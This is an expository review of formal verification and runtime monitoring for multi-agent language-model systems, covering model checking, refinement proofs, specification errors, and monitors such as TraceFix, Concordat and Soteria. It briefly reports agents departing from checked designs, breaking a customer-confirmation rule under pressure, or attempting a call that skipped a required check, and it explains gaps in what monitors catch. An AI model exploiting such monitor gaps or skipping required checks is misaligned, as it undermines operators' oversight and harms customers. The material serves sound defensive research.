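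ProbGuard, which Wang, Poskitt and colleagues presented in 2025, uses such a chain while the agent runs. It groups situations into abstract states, estimates the probabilities of moving between them from recorded runs, and calculates the probability of reaching an unsafe state from each one. If the probability for the agent's current state exceeds a threshold set by the user, ProbGuard intervenes before the agent reaches an unsafe state. The team tested it on household robots and self-driving vehicles. Like test results, its warnings are reliable only if future runs resemble the recorded ones.

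A Markov decision process can combine steps that have probabilities with steps that are free choices. The language model's outputs can then have estimated probabilities while the order in which agents move remains a free choice. The checker computes the probability of failure under the worst order, so nobody has to guess how often a bad order occurs.

### Why the same prompt can give different outputs

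Operators can remove the random draw by setting a language model's temperature to zero, so that it always picks the most probable token. Even then, the same prompt often gives different outputs on ordinary servers.

The reason is that rounding makes the result of a sum depend on the order of the additions. On a computer that keeps three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. Servers process requests in batches, and the size of a batch can change the order in which the processor adds numbers. When two tokens are almost equally probable, the rounding difference can decide which one ranks first, and the rest of the text then follows from that token.

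In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab sent a language model the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". When they used software that adds numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, this software took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26. Developers of SGLang, an open-source server for language models, later reported an average slowdown of about 34% with their own version.

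One customer's output can therefore depend on how many other customers are using the server. A formal model treats this as one more nondeterministic choice. Rounding can also affect the results of neural network verifiers. Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that broke the specification on one computer but not on another because of rounding. In the following year's competition, Ladner and colleagues checked all counterexamples with fixed versions of the software, but acknowledge that cases very close to the boundary still depend on numerical details. Many verification algorithms also assume exact arithmetic, which no running network uses.

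### What replay restores

Some systems record the result of each language-model call and tool call as it happens. If the server crashes, the program restarts from the beginning and uses the recorded results instead of making the calls again, so it returns to the point where it stopped, with the same drafts. Developers can also use the record to reproduce a fault exactly.

Khan uses this kind of replay to justify assuming in his proofs that the output of each call depends only on the data the agent read and the tools it could see. The assumption matters for deciding whether an outdated value did harm. Suppose an agent reads an old date and writes a plan that contradicts the new one. If what it reads fully determines its output, one can ask what it would have written with the new date. But if its output can vary for the same input, it might have written the same plan anyway. Khan accepts this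 objection and says his method classifies the runs it observes, not the range of outputs an agent might produce.

A recording therefore makes one run repeatable but gives no information about other runs. If the change agent's message arrives earlier, the flight agent's prompt is different, and the recording has no answer to it. A proof about all orders of events therefore can't rely on replay and must still treat the language model's answer as an arbitrary choice.

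Replay also cannot undo what happened outside the system. Suppose the server crashes after the bank accepts a payment but before the system records it. On restart, the program finds no record of the payment and sends it again. The usual remedy is to give each payment a unique number and reuse that number when resending, so that the bank can reject the duplicate. In the payment agent's formal model, deleting the approval and paying were a single step, so a crash could not happen between them. Whoever builds the real agent has to make the two actions behave as a single step, which requires the bank's help.

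## Which properties can be stated, and are they the right ones?

A company that wants guarantees about its payment agents has to turn each requirement into a formula. The kind of formula depends on how much of the system's behaviour someone has to examine to find a violation. In the table, □ means "always", ◇ means "eventually", and p W q means that p stays true until q becomes true, or forever if q never does.

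| What to examine | Requirement in words | In logic |
|---|---|---|
| One action | No single payment exceeds 5,000 | □(pay → amount ≤ 5,000) |
| One run | No payment comes before a human approves | ¬pay W approve |
| All agents together | Today's payments by both agents total at most 10,000 | □(s₁ + s₂ ≤ 10,000) |
| Pairs of runs | Salaries have no influence on emails to customers | for all runs r, r′ with the same inputs apart from the salaries: emails(r) = emails(r′) |
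| Probabilities | An inaccurate summary goes out with probability at most 2% | P(◇ inaccurate) ≤ 0.02 |

A program can enforce the payment limit by checking each request on its own. It also needs the history of the run to enforce the approval rule, and the payments of every agent to enforce the daily total. The probability limit applies to all runs, weighted by how likely they are. The Markov chain for invoice summaries gave a probability of 1.25%, which is within the limit.

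The salary rule is about information flow. Suppose an agent that has read the salary file writes to a customer, "We have little room on price this year." Nobody can tell from that email alone whether it reveals anything about the salaries. That depends on what the agent would have written if the salaries had been different, so checking the rule means comparing two runs. Researchers call such requirements hyperproperties.

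Language models complicate this comparison. The formula in the table fails for any agent whose emails depend on a random draw, because two runs can differ even when the salaries are the same. A weaker version requires the set of emails the agent could send to be the same whatever the salaries are. But if the formal model lets the language model return any text, this version is automatically true, even if the real agent copies salaries into its emails. A property proved for each run separately still holds for the real system when the formal model includes extra runs, but the weaker version may not, because the matching emails may appear only in those extra runs.

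A practical solution is to prove a property of single runs instead: no text from the salary file ever enters the prompt of an agent that writes to customers. Ordinary code can enforce this if it also tracks text that other agents wrote after reading the file.

### When separate guarantees do not add up

Suppose a company's two payment agents must not pay more than 10,000 a day between them, and a team has proved that neither agent ever pays more than 6,000 a day. Together, the proofs guarantee only that the total never exceeds 12,000. If one agent pays 6,000 and the other 5,000, each stays within its own limit, but the total of 11,000 breaks the joint limit.

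Limits of 5,000 each would add up correctly, but then neither agent could pay an invoice for 6,000, even on a day when the other pays nothing. A shared budget avoids this. Ordinary code stores the amount b that is left for the day and accepts a payment of x only if x ≤ b. As with bookings, the comparison, the deduction and the payment must form a single step. The invariant is then

s₁ + s₂ + b = 10,000, with b ≥ 0,

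and the joint limit follows. The same argument works for any number of agents, whereas with separate limits every new agent would bring another 6,000 of spending.

Permissions have the same problem. *Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems* describes an agent that has no access to a sensitive tool and passes a harmless-looking task to an agent that does. Each agent uses only the tools it is permitted to use, yet the first agent indirectly uses the sensitive one. A joint rule could require every agent in the delegation chain to have permission for the tool.

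Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) write in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, a report from the Gradient Institute in Australia, that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents." They argue that this is true even when one organization controls every agent. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion, because accidents can arise from interactions even when every component works as designed.

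Some joint failures are much harder to express as a formula than overspending. One of the six that Reid and colleagues describe is conformity bias, in which agents reinforce each other's errors instead of judging independently. One can prove that the code collects every agent's answer before showing any agent the others' answers. That removes one cause of conformity, but agents that use the same language model may still make the same mistake.

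### A list of thirty properties

*Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems* lists 30 properties for systems in which a host agent splits a user's request into sub-tasks and hands them to other agents and tools. Of these, 16 apply to the host agent and 14 to the life cycle of a sub-task, which moves through states such as "ready", "dispatching", "in progress" and "completed".

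One of the safety properties is that a sub-task starts only after every sub-task it depends on has completed. In a financial planner, for example, the investment has to wait for the risk calculation. In simplified form, the formula is

AG(start(t) → every sub-task that t depends on has completed),

where AG means "in every state of every run". One of the liveness properties is that every request eventually gets a response:

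AG(request → AF response),

where AF means "eventually, however the run continues".

The ordering rule holds even if the risk calculation completes with the wrong figure, and the response rule holds even if the response is "Sorry, I can't help." Another property allows calls only to agents and tools that have passed validation, but the paper assumes that validation works correctly. The list contains no information-flow rules or probability limits because the paper's two logics, linear temporal logic (LTL) and computation tree logic (CTL), cannot express them.

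### Which real failures could a proof exclude?

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents more than 1,600 annotated runs from seven frameworks for building multi-agent systems. It distinguishes 14 kinds of failure in three groups: system design, misalignment between agents, and verification of the result. The April 2025 version attributed about 42%, 37% and 21% of failures to these groups, but the percentages have changed between revisions.

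A proof about coordination covers which steps happen, in what order, and which messages arrive. It can exclude part of several of these failures.

| Failure | What a coordination proof can exclude | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping too early | A final answer before every required step has run | A required step that did its work badly |
| Missing verification | An answer that goes out without a check | A check that accepts wrong answers |
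| Repeating a step | A second identical tool call | The same work in different words |
| Losing the conversation history | The loss of stored messages | A reply that takes no account of them |
| Ignoring another agent's input | An action before the input arrives | An action that disregards the input |
| Withholding information | A message without a required field | A field with an incomplete answer |

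Other failures, such as an agent disobeying the task description, failing to ask for clarification, or acting against its own stated reasoning, depend almost entirely on what the text means. A coordination proof does little to prevent them. *Maat* (2026) presents software that applies fixed checks when agents hand over work, and it matches some of the same failures to those checks. It calls this conceptual coverage and does not claim to have solved all of them.

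The right properties to verify also depend on the system's architecture. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies agents that each keep their own private context. It reports that lost history, conversation resets and repeated steps, as Cemri and colleagues define them, do not arise in such systems. These are some of the easiest failures for a proof to exclude. Other failures arise instead, such as when no agent discovers that another has the capability the task needs.

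The booking fault does not appear among the 14 kinds. Khan looked for such faults in 600 of the recorded runs and found none. According to Khan, failure taxonomies lack them because benchmarks rarely make agents compete for shared data. The result is therefore weak evidence about systems in which agents do compete for it.

Bug reports suggest that coordination causes many problems in multi-agent systems. In *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), 22.0% of reported issues concern orchestration and execution, and 14.7% concern memory and state. A proof could rule out only some of these. The same study found that 27 of 128 unsolved issues involved problems that were hard to reproduce. A model checker's counterexample can help developers reproduce such a problem if the formal model contains the fault.

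### From sentences to formulas

Turning a sentence into a formula requires deciding what its terms refer to and how they relate over time. One example is the rule "The agent must not pay unless a manager approves", where paying and approving are events that each take one step. As before, N is the number of payments and G the number of approvals. The table shows whether three possible formulas for this rule hold on two short runs.

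| Formula | Meaning | Approve, pay | Approve, pay, pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| □(pay → approve) | Payment and approval happen in the same step | violated | violated |
| ¬pay W approve | No payment comes before the first approval | satisfied | satisfied |
| □(N ≤ G) | There are never more payments than approvals | satisfied | violated |

The company probably wants □(N ≤ G), because under ¬pay W approve, one approval in January would permit every payment for the rest of the year.

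Language models also have trouble with "unless". In *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025), GPT-4o translated 112 requirements from two aerospace systems into LTL and got 49 right. In one of its errors, it treated "unless" as a simple negation, although the requirement meant "until a condition occurs".

A formal specification can be well formed and still describe the wrong problem. In *Planetarium*, Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues (2024) had language models translate descriptions of planning problems into a formal language that planning software can read. They then tested whether each output described the same problem as a reference version, even if it was written differently. Of GPT-4o's outputs, 96.1% were syntactically valid and 94.4% described a problem that a planner could solve, but only 24.8% described the right one. In most cases, a planner would therefore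 have returned a correct plan for the wrong problem. Dantas and colleagues, who report a range of 24.8% to 34.2% for one benchmark, call specification the bottleneck. They give seven of their nine main claims the lowest certainty rating.

Newer measurements show the same gap. *LTLGuard* (2026) makes small language models follow the grammar of LTL and shows them similar examples. For Mistral-7B, this raised the share of syntactically valid formulas from 10.0% to 92.8%, but the share of correct formulas only from 7.1% to 38.5%. The larger Mistral-Nemo-12B reached 67.1% correct in its best configuration. *NeuroNL2LTL* (Quansah and Bonnah, 2026) trained a translator with rewards from an automatic checker. The checker confirmed that 86% of the translator's formulas were neither contradictory nor true of every possible run, but only 28% were equivalent to the reference formula.

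These figures come from small or older language models, and the frontier models of 2026 probably do better. Scoring against a single reference formula can also mark a legitimate reading as wrong. But better grammar alone will not make formulas match what the user meant, because checking whether a formula is well formed requires no information about that meaning.

People also make mistakes when translating properties into formulas. One of the thirty properties above is described as "it is always possible to reach a state in which the host agent replies". Its formula is EF(response), which means that at least one run leads to a reply. A checker normally evaluates this only in the start state, so a host agent that can get stuck forever still satisfies it if some other run leads to a reply. The formula that matches the wording is AG EF(response), which requires that a reply be possible from every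 reachable state.

### True for the wrong reason

A formula of the form "if p, then q" is true whenever p is false. Suppose a company requires two approvals for every payment above 10,000:

□(large → two approvals).

An engineer gives the formal model only two payment amounts, 100 and 500, to keep the number of states small. The checker reports that the property holds, but it is only vacuously true, because the formal model contains no large payments. It would hold even if the code never asked for approval.

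The automatic check that Quansah and Bonnah use would not catch this, because it rejects only formulas that are true of every possible run or of none. This formula is true of some runs and false of others. The fault comes from combining the formula with the formal model.

A simple test for vacuity is to replace "two approvals" with "false" and run the checker again. The new formula, □(large → false), means that large payments never happen. If this formula also holds, the original result was vacuous. One can also have the checker search for a run that contains a large payment. If there is none, the formal model needs more amounts.

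### Testing a specification

A specification can also be too weak without being vacuous, so the specification itself needs testing. The easiest tests are a few short example runs, which people who know the business write down and mark as acceptable or not before anyone writes the formula. The run "approve, pay, pay" is enough to distinguish ¬pay W approve from □(N ≤ G), because it satisfies the first and violates the second.

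An engineer can also test a specification by mutation, which means deliberately breaking the formal model and checking whether the specification is violated. Suppose the payment agent's code no longer deletes used approvals, so that one approval allows any number of payments. The formula ¬pay W approve still holds for the broken version, which shows that it is too weak, while □(N ≤ G) fails as it should. If a mutation violates nothing, either a requirement is missing or the removed part was unnecessary.

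People also need to review counterexamples, because the error may be in the specification rather than the system. The list of thirty properties requires that a sub-task in "dispatching" eventually reaches "in progress", and that a cancelled sub-task stays cancelled. In the same paper, users can cancel a sub-task at various points. If dispatching is one of them, a checker will report a run in which the user cancels during dispatching. The system did nothing wrong in that run, so the fix is to change the first requirement to accept cancellation as an outcome.

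Reviewers who cannot read logic need other help. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) asks language models to explain which phrase of a requirement each part of the formula represents. This can speed up a review, but a language model can explain the rule correctly and still give an incorrect formula. A safer aid is to get two independent translations and have a program search for a run that satisfies one but not the other. If it finds one, the reviewer can judge, without reading either formula, whether that run is acceptable.

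### Harm, deception and narrower stand-ins

Some of the most important requirements have no agreed definition. Suppose an agent cancels a customer's home insurance at the customer's request, and the house burns down a week later. Whether the agent harmed the customer depends on what counts as a cause, how far ahead the agent should have looked, and what it should have done instead. Anyone writing a formula for "never harms a customer" would have to settle all three questions.

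Deception is hard to define for other reasons. A speaker can mislead with a true statement or make a false one by mistake, so many definitions refer to what the speaker believes and intends. Researchers disagree about whether language models have beliefs or intentions, and the formal models described so far have no variables for either.

Supporters of verification can reply that narrower stand-ins are still worth proving. One stand-in for honesty is

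□(tells the customer that a refund was paid → the refund is in the ledger).

This is provable if ordinary code both checks the ledger and writes the sentence. If the language model writes freely, someone first has to decide whether "your money is on its way" counts as the same claim. Even without a general theory of harm, a company might prove useful properties, such as that no agent deletes data without a backup or makes a payment without approval.

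Whether a set of stand-ins is good enough is an empirical question. Reid and colleagues base their approach to risk analysis on validity, which includes whether an assessment measures what it claims to measure. An operator can test stand-ins against the same standard by going through past incidents and counting those in which every rule held. If customers lost money in 100 incidents and no rule was broken in 30 of them, the operator can study those 30 to work out which rule to add next.

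## Does the running system behave as the proof says?

A proof about the booking system covers every run of its formal model, but travellers deal with code on a server and a language model that may not follow its prompt. Engineers can connect ordinary code to the formal model by proving refinement, which means that every behaviour of the code is one the formal model allows. Nobody can yet prove this about a language model large enough to run an agent. Engineers can instead place a runtime monitor between the agent and the outside world to check each action and block any that the formal model does not allow.

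### Matching code to a formal model

The code's state contains much that the formal model omits, such as log files and half-sent network packets. A refinement proof therefore uses an abstraction function α, which turns each state of the code into a state of the formal model by leaving such details out. Write c₀ for the start state of the code and a₀ for that of the formal model. The proof has two parts:

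1. α(c₀) = a₀.
2. Whenever the code can step from c to c′, either the formal model can step from α(c) to α(c′), or α(c) = α(c′).

The case α(c) = α(c′) covers steps such as writing a log entry, which change nothing the formal model includes. By induction, every run of the code corresponds to a run of the formal model, apart from repeated states. So if no run of the formal model contains an outdated booking, no run of the code does either.

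Suppose the code compares version numbers in one network call and books in another, and the change agent writes a new date between the two calls. The formal model has no step that books with an old version number, so Part 2 fails at the second call and shows the engineer where the code departs from the design.

This kind of refinement carries safety properties over to the code, but not liveness properties. A program that starts up and then hangs satisfies both parts, because its state never changes. Someone has to prove separately that the code keeps making progress.

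### Khan's verified runtimes

Khan wrote refinement proofs for runtimes, the software that runs agents and manages their shared data. He begins by listing faults that can occur when an agent reads data, spends a minute generating a plan, and then acts on it.

| Fault | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stale generation | Another agent changes a value between an agent's read and its write | The flight agent books the old date |
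| Phantom tool | A tool disappears after the agent has planned to use it | The agent calls a seat-selection tool that no longer exists |
| Causal cascade | A result survives although the work it relied on was withdrawn | A hotel booking remains for a cancelled trip plan |
| Tool-effect reordering | Actions take effect in a different order from the one the agent issued | A website opens before its database exists |
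| Split view | Two agents read different values from two copies of the same data | One agent has 14 June and the other has 21 June |

Stale generation occurs exactly when one agent reads a record at time r and writes its results at time w, and another agent writes a different value to the record between r and w. For each of the first four faults, TLC found a short run that shows the fault with at most two agents. Split view needs several copies of the data, so Khan uses a separate formal model for it.

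The runtimes prevent stale generation in two ways. Under pessimistic locking, an agent locks the records it needs before reading them, and the runtime denies other agents access to them until that agent has finished. Under snapshot isolation, agents read without locking, and the runtime rejects an agent's write if anything the agent read has since changed. The version numbers in the repaired booking system work on the same principle.

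Khan wrote the runtimes in Rust and used Verus, a tool that checks proofs about Rust programs. The refinement proofs account for 84 of the development's 274 proof obligations. For snapshot isolation, he also verified the function that decides whether to accept a write. The runtime calls that same function, so the proof covers the code that makes this decision when the system runs.

The proofs still depend on things that Khan did not prove. Khan assumes that Verus, its solver and its standard library are correct, and that two different names in the program never turn into the same number in the formal model. Khan also assumes that Rust's locks work correctly, because the refinement describes one operation at a time and relies on a lock to keep operations from overlapping. Khan sets out the missing facts about locks as three statements for someone else to prove. A separate tool searched every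 execution of the locking pattern for two, three and four threads and found no lost update, but the search does not cover more threads. The work also assumes that no agent is malicious.

The machine-checked proofs do not use Khan's assumption that the same input always gives the same output, since they let an agent write any value. To find out how often an outdated value changes what an agent does, Khan reran the agents' tasks with the current value in place of the outdated one. A reviewer that assessed the shared document changed its verdict in all 43 cases. An engineer that also had other information changed its answer in 18 of 33 cases, and an editor that wrote its own text changed its answer in none of 100. Counting reads of outdated values can therefore greatly overstate the harm.

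### Measured rates and costs

Khan ran three small teams of GPT-4o agents, with 100 sessions for each team under each runtime. Without protection, stale generation occurred in every session of a team with an editor and a reviewer, in 33% of sessions of a three-agent team that handled support tickets, and in no sessions of a team whose planner finished before its executor began. With pessimistic locking, it occurred in no sessions of any team. With snapshot isolation, it occurred only in the ticket team, in 3% of sessions.

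Those 3% arose because the agents violated an assumption in the proof. By default, snapshot isolation checks only operations that write something, and Khan proved that it prevents stale generation if every operation writes. In three sessions, an agent read the first version of a ticket and passed its decision on without writing anything, so the runtime never checked whether the ticket had changed. A stricter version also checks operations that only read, and its proof doesn't need this assumption.

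Protection cost less than Khan had expected. Snapshot isolation added about 8% to the tokens used by one team, and he could detect no added cost when he compared average sessions. Pessimistic locking raised the cost of the ticket team by 62% with GPT-4o and by 124% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a separate test with GPT-4o mini, in which up to 16 agents competed for the same data, the extra tokens under snapshot isolation closely followed

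overhead ≈ 108% × share of writes rejected.

Each rejected write thus costs about one repeated draft. If the runtime rejects 10% of writes, the agents use about 11% more tokens.

Khan designed the workloads to produce or suppress stale generation, so the rates don't estimate how often it happens in practice. The editor and the reviewer both had to read the document before either wrote to it, which guarantees the fault. In another experiment, he modelled six scenarios on public examples for agent frameworks. The fault occurred in 90 of 100 sessions of the one scenario with a shared workspace, and in none of the 500 sessions of the other five. Khan is an independent researcher who wrote the runtimes, proofs and workloads alone. Anyone with Verus can recheck the proofs, but the measurements would be more convincing if another team repeated them on its own agents.

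### A lost update in deer-flow

In the fault that Khan reproduced in ByteDance's deer-flow, users could see a to-do list while the agents worked, but the list disappeared when the run finished. Deer-flow uses LangGraph, a framework in which the steps of a workflow share named values. By default, LangGraph keeps only the last value written. A late step returned an update with an empty to-do field, which overwrote the list without any error message.

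Khan ran the default version and two to-do items disappeared. With deer-flow's merge rule, which combines an update with the existing list, both remained. He then used Verus to prove that the final value contains every contribution under a rule that appends each update, and to give an example of a run in which the default rule loses one. The proof covers a formal model of LangGraph's update rule, but doesn't show that LangGraph's code refines that model.

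The repair also caused a problem outside the proof. According to Khan, the merge rule conflicted with a component from the related library LangChain that declared the same to-do field with an incompatible type. Removing the rule would resolve the conflict but bring back the lost update. Each component's rule was workable on its own, but the developers still had to make them compatible.

Khan found a reordering fault in LangGraph as well. When a language model requests several tool calls in one turn, LangGraph's standard tool executor starts them all at once. Khan gave agents five tools for setting up a website, from creating the database to opening the site to visitors. GPT-4o mini requested several calls together in all 30 turns, and in 22 of them the actions took effect in the wrong order. Some runs sent visitors to a database that did not exist yet. The conversation record still listed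 the results in the order of the requests, so a developer reading it would have seen nothing wrong.

Claude Haiku 4.5 made one call per turn and never triggered the fault. Running the calls one after another removed the fault for every language model tested. Because the tools and their delays were simulated, the rate of 22 in 30 does not indicate how often the fault would occur in a real deployment. But a formal model can easily go wrong here, since one that represents the five requests as five steps in order would omit runs that this executor allows.

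### What a monitor can enforce

Refinement covers the code around the language model. The agent's choices need a monitor that checks each requested action against the run so far. The monitor should block an action if allowing it would violate the specification no matter what happened afterwards. Every violation of a safety property has a point after which no continuation can satisfy the property. Liveness violations have no such point, so a monitor that can only block actions can enforce safety properties at most.

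The monitor cannot enforce every safety property either. The requirement that the change agent confirm within ten minutes is a safety property, but an agent violates it by failing to act, which leaves the monitor no action to block. The monitor could send a standard confirmation itself, but it would then be doing part of the agent's job. A monitor also needs a condition it can compute. It can compare a payment with a limit, but it cannot determine whether a summary is accurate without another judgement that may be wrong. The rule that salaries have no influence on emails compares two runs, so a monitor that observes only the run in progress cannot check it directly.

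The monitor's check can go out of date before the action takes effect, as can the flight agent's comparison of version numbers. *Epistemic-Probabilistic Model for Guarded Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2026) therefore requires the check and the resulting change to use the same version of the state. If the version has changed, the monitor has to check again.

### TraceFix: checked designs, running agents

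Xia, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TraceFix*, measured what happens when language models carry out a design that has passed a model checker. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 plain-language descriptions of 48 tasks, such as building software or planning drug research, and had it design how agents would coordinate on each one. Claude first listed the agents, the locks they share, the channels between them, and the kinds of message each channel may carry. It then wrote a program for each agent in PlusCal, a notation similar to pseudocode that translates automatically into TLA+. Where an agent makes a decision, such as whether to approve a draft, the program allows either outcome and the model checker, TLC, explores both.

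TLC checked that the agents cannot deadlock, that no two agents hold the same lock, and that agents that finish leave no locks held and no messages unread. If it found a violation, the language model received the counterexample, edited the programs and submitted them again.

Thirty of the 48 designs (62.5%) passed without repair, and the other 18 passed after one to four repairs. Only 4 of the 16 hard tasks passed without repair, compared with 14 of the 16 easy ones. All nine tasks that used locks but no messages passed without repair. Xia and colleagues attribute this to a well-known pattern, taking locks in alphabetical order, which language models reproduce reliably. The largest completed search visited 7.7 million states and took 45 seconds.

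In that largest task, seven agents write a survey paper together. In the first design, the data analyst stopped after serving each researcher once. TLC returned a 97-step run in which the reviewer sends a section back and the researcher asks the analyst for new figures, but gets no reply because the analyst has stopped. The reviewer then waits for the researcher, and the editor for the reviewer. In the repaired design, the analyst keeps accepting requests until every researcher has finished. A further repair removed a similar fault from the reviewer.

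Xia and colleagues then copied each agent's checked program into its prompt and ran the agents on simulated versions of the tasks, injecting up to two faults. They compared four arrangements, with 432 runs each. The table gives the results for GPT-5 mini. Livelock means that agents keep acting without making progress.

| Arrangement | Runs that met every objective | Runs that ended in deadlock or livelock |
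|---|---|---|
| Checked design in prompts, with a monitor | 81.5% | 8.8% |
| Checked design in prompts only | 69.7% | 21.1% |
| Mediator that handles all locks and messages | 44.7% | 4.5% |
| Group chat with no locks or channels | 29.3% | 32.6% |

The first two arrangements gave agents the same tools and similar prompts, so the monitor probably accounts for most of the difference between them. The monitor rejected 1,354 operations, about three per run. The mediator had the lowest rate of deadlock and livelock but met every objective in fewer than half its runs. It could not adapt the plan when a tool failed unexpectedly. A buyer who compared only deadlock rates would choose the mediator and get much less work done.

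Xia and colleagues tested the effect of model checking alone by keeping the monitor and comparing two designs for each of 15 tasks, one that had passed TLC and one that had failed. The rate of deadlock and livelock was 14.1% for the designs that passed and 31.1% for those that failed. With 270 runs split evenly, that is about 19 of 135 against 42 of 135. The comparison includes only tasks with a design that failed, so the result does not apply to the 30 tasks whose first design passed.

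One pair of designs shows why ordinary tests can miss such faults. In the design that failed, a developer agent and a build agent could each hold a lock the other needed, and a reviewer could stop too early. Without injected faults, both designs met every objective. With two injected faults, the failed design met 70.8% of objectives on average, while the repaired design still met all of them. None of the failed design's nine runs counted as a deadlock or livelock, although TLC had shown that the design could deadlock.

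### Why deadlock-free designs still got stuck

TLC found all 48 final designs free of deadlock, yet 8.8% of the monitored runs ended in deadlock or livelock. Both results can be correct because the running agents were not a refinement of the designs.

The largest gap is that the monitor did not check the order of steps. It checked whether an agent may ever use a given lock or channel, but not whether the design allows it at that point. If every agent should take lock A before lock B, an agent that takes B first still passes the monitor, and can then wait forever for A while another agent holds A and waits for B. Only the prompt kept agents to the right order, and Xia and colleagues attribute the remaining deadlocks to agents that departed from it.

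By contrast, none of the 864 monitored runs across two language models violated the rule that two agents never hold the same lock. TLC had checked this rule too, but the runtime also enforced it with real locks. The group chats, which had no such locks, produced 879 violations with GPT-5 mini alone.

The 8.8% also includes livelock, which TLC did not check. Xia and colleagues left liveness out because a check that required every loop to end would reject legitimate designs, such as one in which a reviewer can keep rejecting a draft.

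The search normally limited each channel to three waiting messages. This limit probably explains few of the failures, because TLC reports any run that would exceed it as a violation instead of ignoring the run. Xia and colleagues repeated the search for five of the hard tasks with limits of three, five and seven. Four passed at every limit, and the fifth always timed out. Agents that depart from the design could still send more messages than the formal model allows.

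Some repairs made the formal model match the task less closely. Five of the 29 repair attempts were made after a search took too long. These repairs lowered the model's message limit or simplified how its agents retry failed work, but the simulated tasks kept the original retries, so the proof covered fewer runs than the agents could produce. In the paired comparison, the checked design showed no benefit on one such task and only a moderate benefit on another.

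Enforcement mattered more with a weaker language model. When Xia and colleagues replaced GPT-5 mini with GPT-5 nano, average completion fell by about 15 percentage points with the monitor or the mediator, but by 30 to 36 points with prompts or chat alone.

### Keeping agents to the order of steps

As a remedy, Xia and colleagues propose a counter for each agent that records that agent's place in the checked program. The monitor could then reject an operation that comes too early or too late, and every operation it accepted would be a step of the design. An agent could still stop working, so this would not guarantee that the task gets done.

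*Concordat* (2026) also enforces order in a similar way, by making each tool available only in certain states of a conversation. In one example, an airline agent must describe a cancellation and get an explicit "yes" from the customer before carrying it out. Most frameworks state such rules in the prompt and give the agent all its tools at every turn. On airline tasks from τ-bench, including a version that put the agent under pressure, a standard agent broke the rule with both language models tested. The Concordat agent never broke it and completed about as many tasks.

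*Soteria* (2026) can restrict an agent to plans that it has fully verified, and blocks any tool call that the plan does not allow in the current state. In one recorded run, the language model made a call that would have skipped a required check. Soteria blocked the call and returned a list of the actions available, and the model then corrected itself. Such a list gives an agent a way to continue. However, the plan also needs a step for tool failures, or strict enforcement may leave the agent stuck like the agents under the mediator.

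### Decisions based on old news

When agents run on different machines, a monitor also has to work with incomplete information. *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (Bollig, 2026) gives the example of a software team with four agents. Orchestrator sends out a code change and proposes the merge, TestRunner tests the change, Security scans it, and Committer decides whether to merge it. Committer may merge only if the tests have passed with no later failure that it could know about. The scan has to meet a similar condition, and both results must concern the version Committer is about to merge.

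Bollig writes the condition on the tests as

@TestRunner((status ≠ failed ∧ status ≠ pending) S status = passed).

The operator S means "since". The formula requires that, as of the latest TestRunner event known to Committer, the tests had passed and had not failed or restarted since passing. An event is known to Committer if a chain of messages and local steps leads from it to Committer's decision.

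Each agent keeps track of this with a vector clock, a list of how many events it knows about from each agent. Suppose TestRunner starts a test (event 1), records a pass (event 2) and sends the result (event 3). That message carries the number 3 and the current values of the formulas. TestRunner then finds a failure (event 4) and sends an update (event 5) that is still in transit. The TestRunner entry in Committer's clock is still 3, so Committer evaluates the formula as of event 3 and gets "true". The clock also prevents old information from replacing newer information when messages arrive out of order.

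Bollig proved that the value each agent computes in this way always equals the value that the formula's definition gives for the agent's current event. He checked the theorem in Lean, but the Lean proof covers the monitoring algorithm only in mathematical form. It does not cover the finite tables and executable code that a real program uses, so the Python implementation has not yet been proved to match the algorithm. The monitor adds little overhead. For the code-review rule, it takes less than 0.1 milliseconds per event and adds 1.2 kilobytes to each message. In another test, the added data grew from 1.1 kilobytes with 2 agents to 17 kilobytes with 32.

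Someone still has to write the correct rule. Bollig asked GPT-6 Astra to generate two small workflows with rules of this kind, three times each. All six final versions returned the expected results. In one attempt, though, the language model first applied "since" to the wrong agent's history and corrected the error only after its own tests exposed it.

Bollig and colleagues had suggested monitors like this for enforcing safety properties in workflows they generate from a single description. But in the example, Committer merges code that has already failed a test. The monitor is still correct, because the rule refers only to what Committer could know. Asking TestRunner for its latest result just before the merge would make such a merge less likely, but a test could still fail after the reply. To prevent this, TestRunner would have to hold back new results until the merge is complete, so that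 the check and the merge behave as a single step.

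## What do today's tools and products guarantee?

Companies can already download or buy tools that check agents against rules. A tool's guarantee may cover every path through a workflow, every request that reaches a gateway, or every sequence of tool calls in a run. Each guarantee also depends on assumptions about the rules and the surrounding system.

### Workflow graphs checked before deployment

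Frameworks such as LangGraph and CrewAI let a developer define an agent system as a graph. Each node is a step, such as a language-model call, a tool call or a human review, and each edge is a permitted transition between steps. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) extracts this graph from the program automatically, so nobody has to write a formal model.

Agentproof then runs six checks for faults in how the graph's nodes are connected. Suppose the developer of an email agent adds a node that drafts replies to ordinary messages but forgets to connect it to the node that sends them. The agent still sends replies to urgent messages, but its other replies remain drafts. A test reveals this only if it includes an ordinary message. Agentproof finds the dead end without running the agent and prints the path that leads to it.

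The check for human approval has a weak and a strong form. The weak form only checks that the graph contains a human-review node, even if the payment happens on another branch. The strong form removes all human-review nodes and searches from the start. If the search still reaches the payment tool, some path leads to a payment that no human has reviewed.

Agentproof can also check rules about the order of steps. If it finds no violation, no path through the graph breaks the rule, whatever the language model outputs at each branch. It may raise false alarms about paths that can never occur in practice, and Xavier and colleagues did not measure how often this happens.

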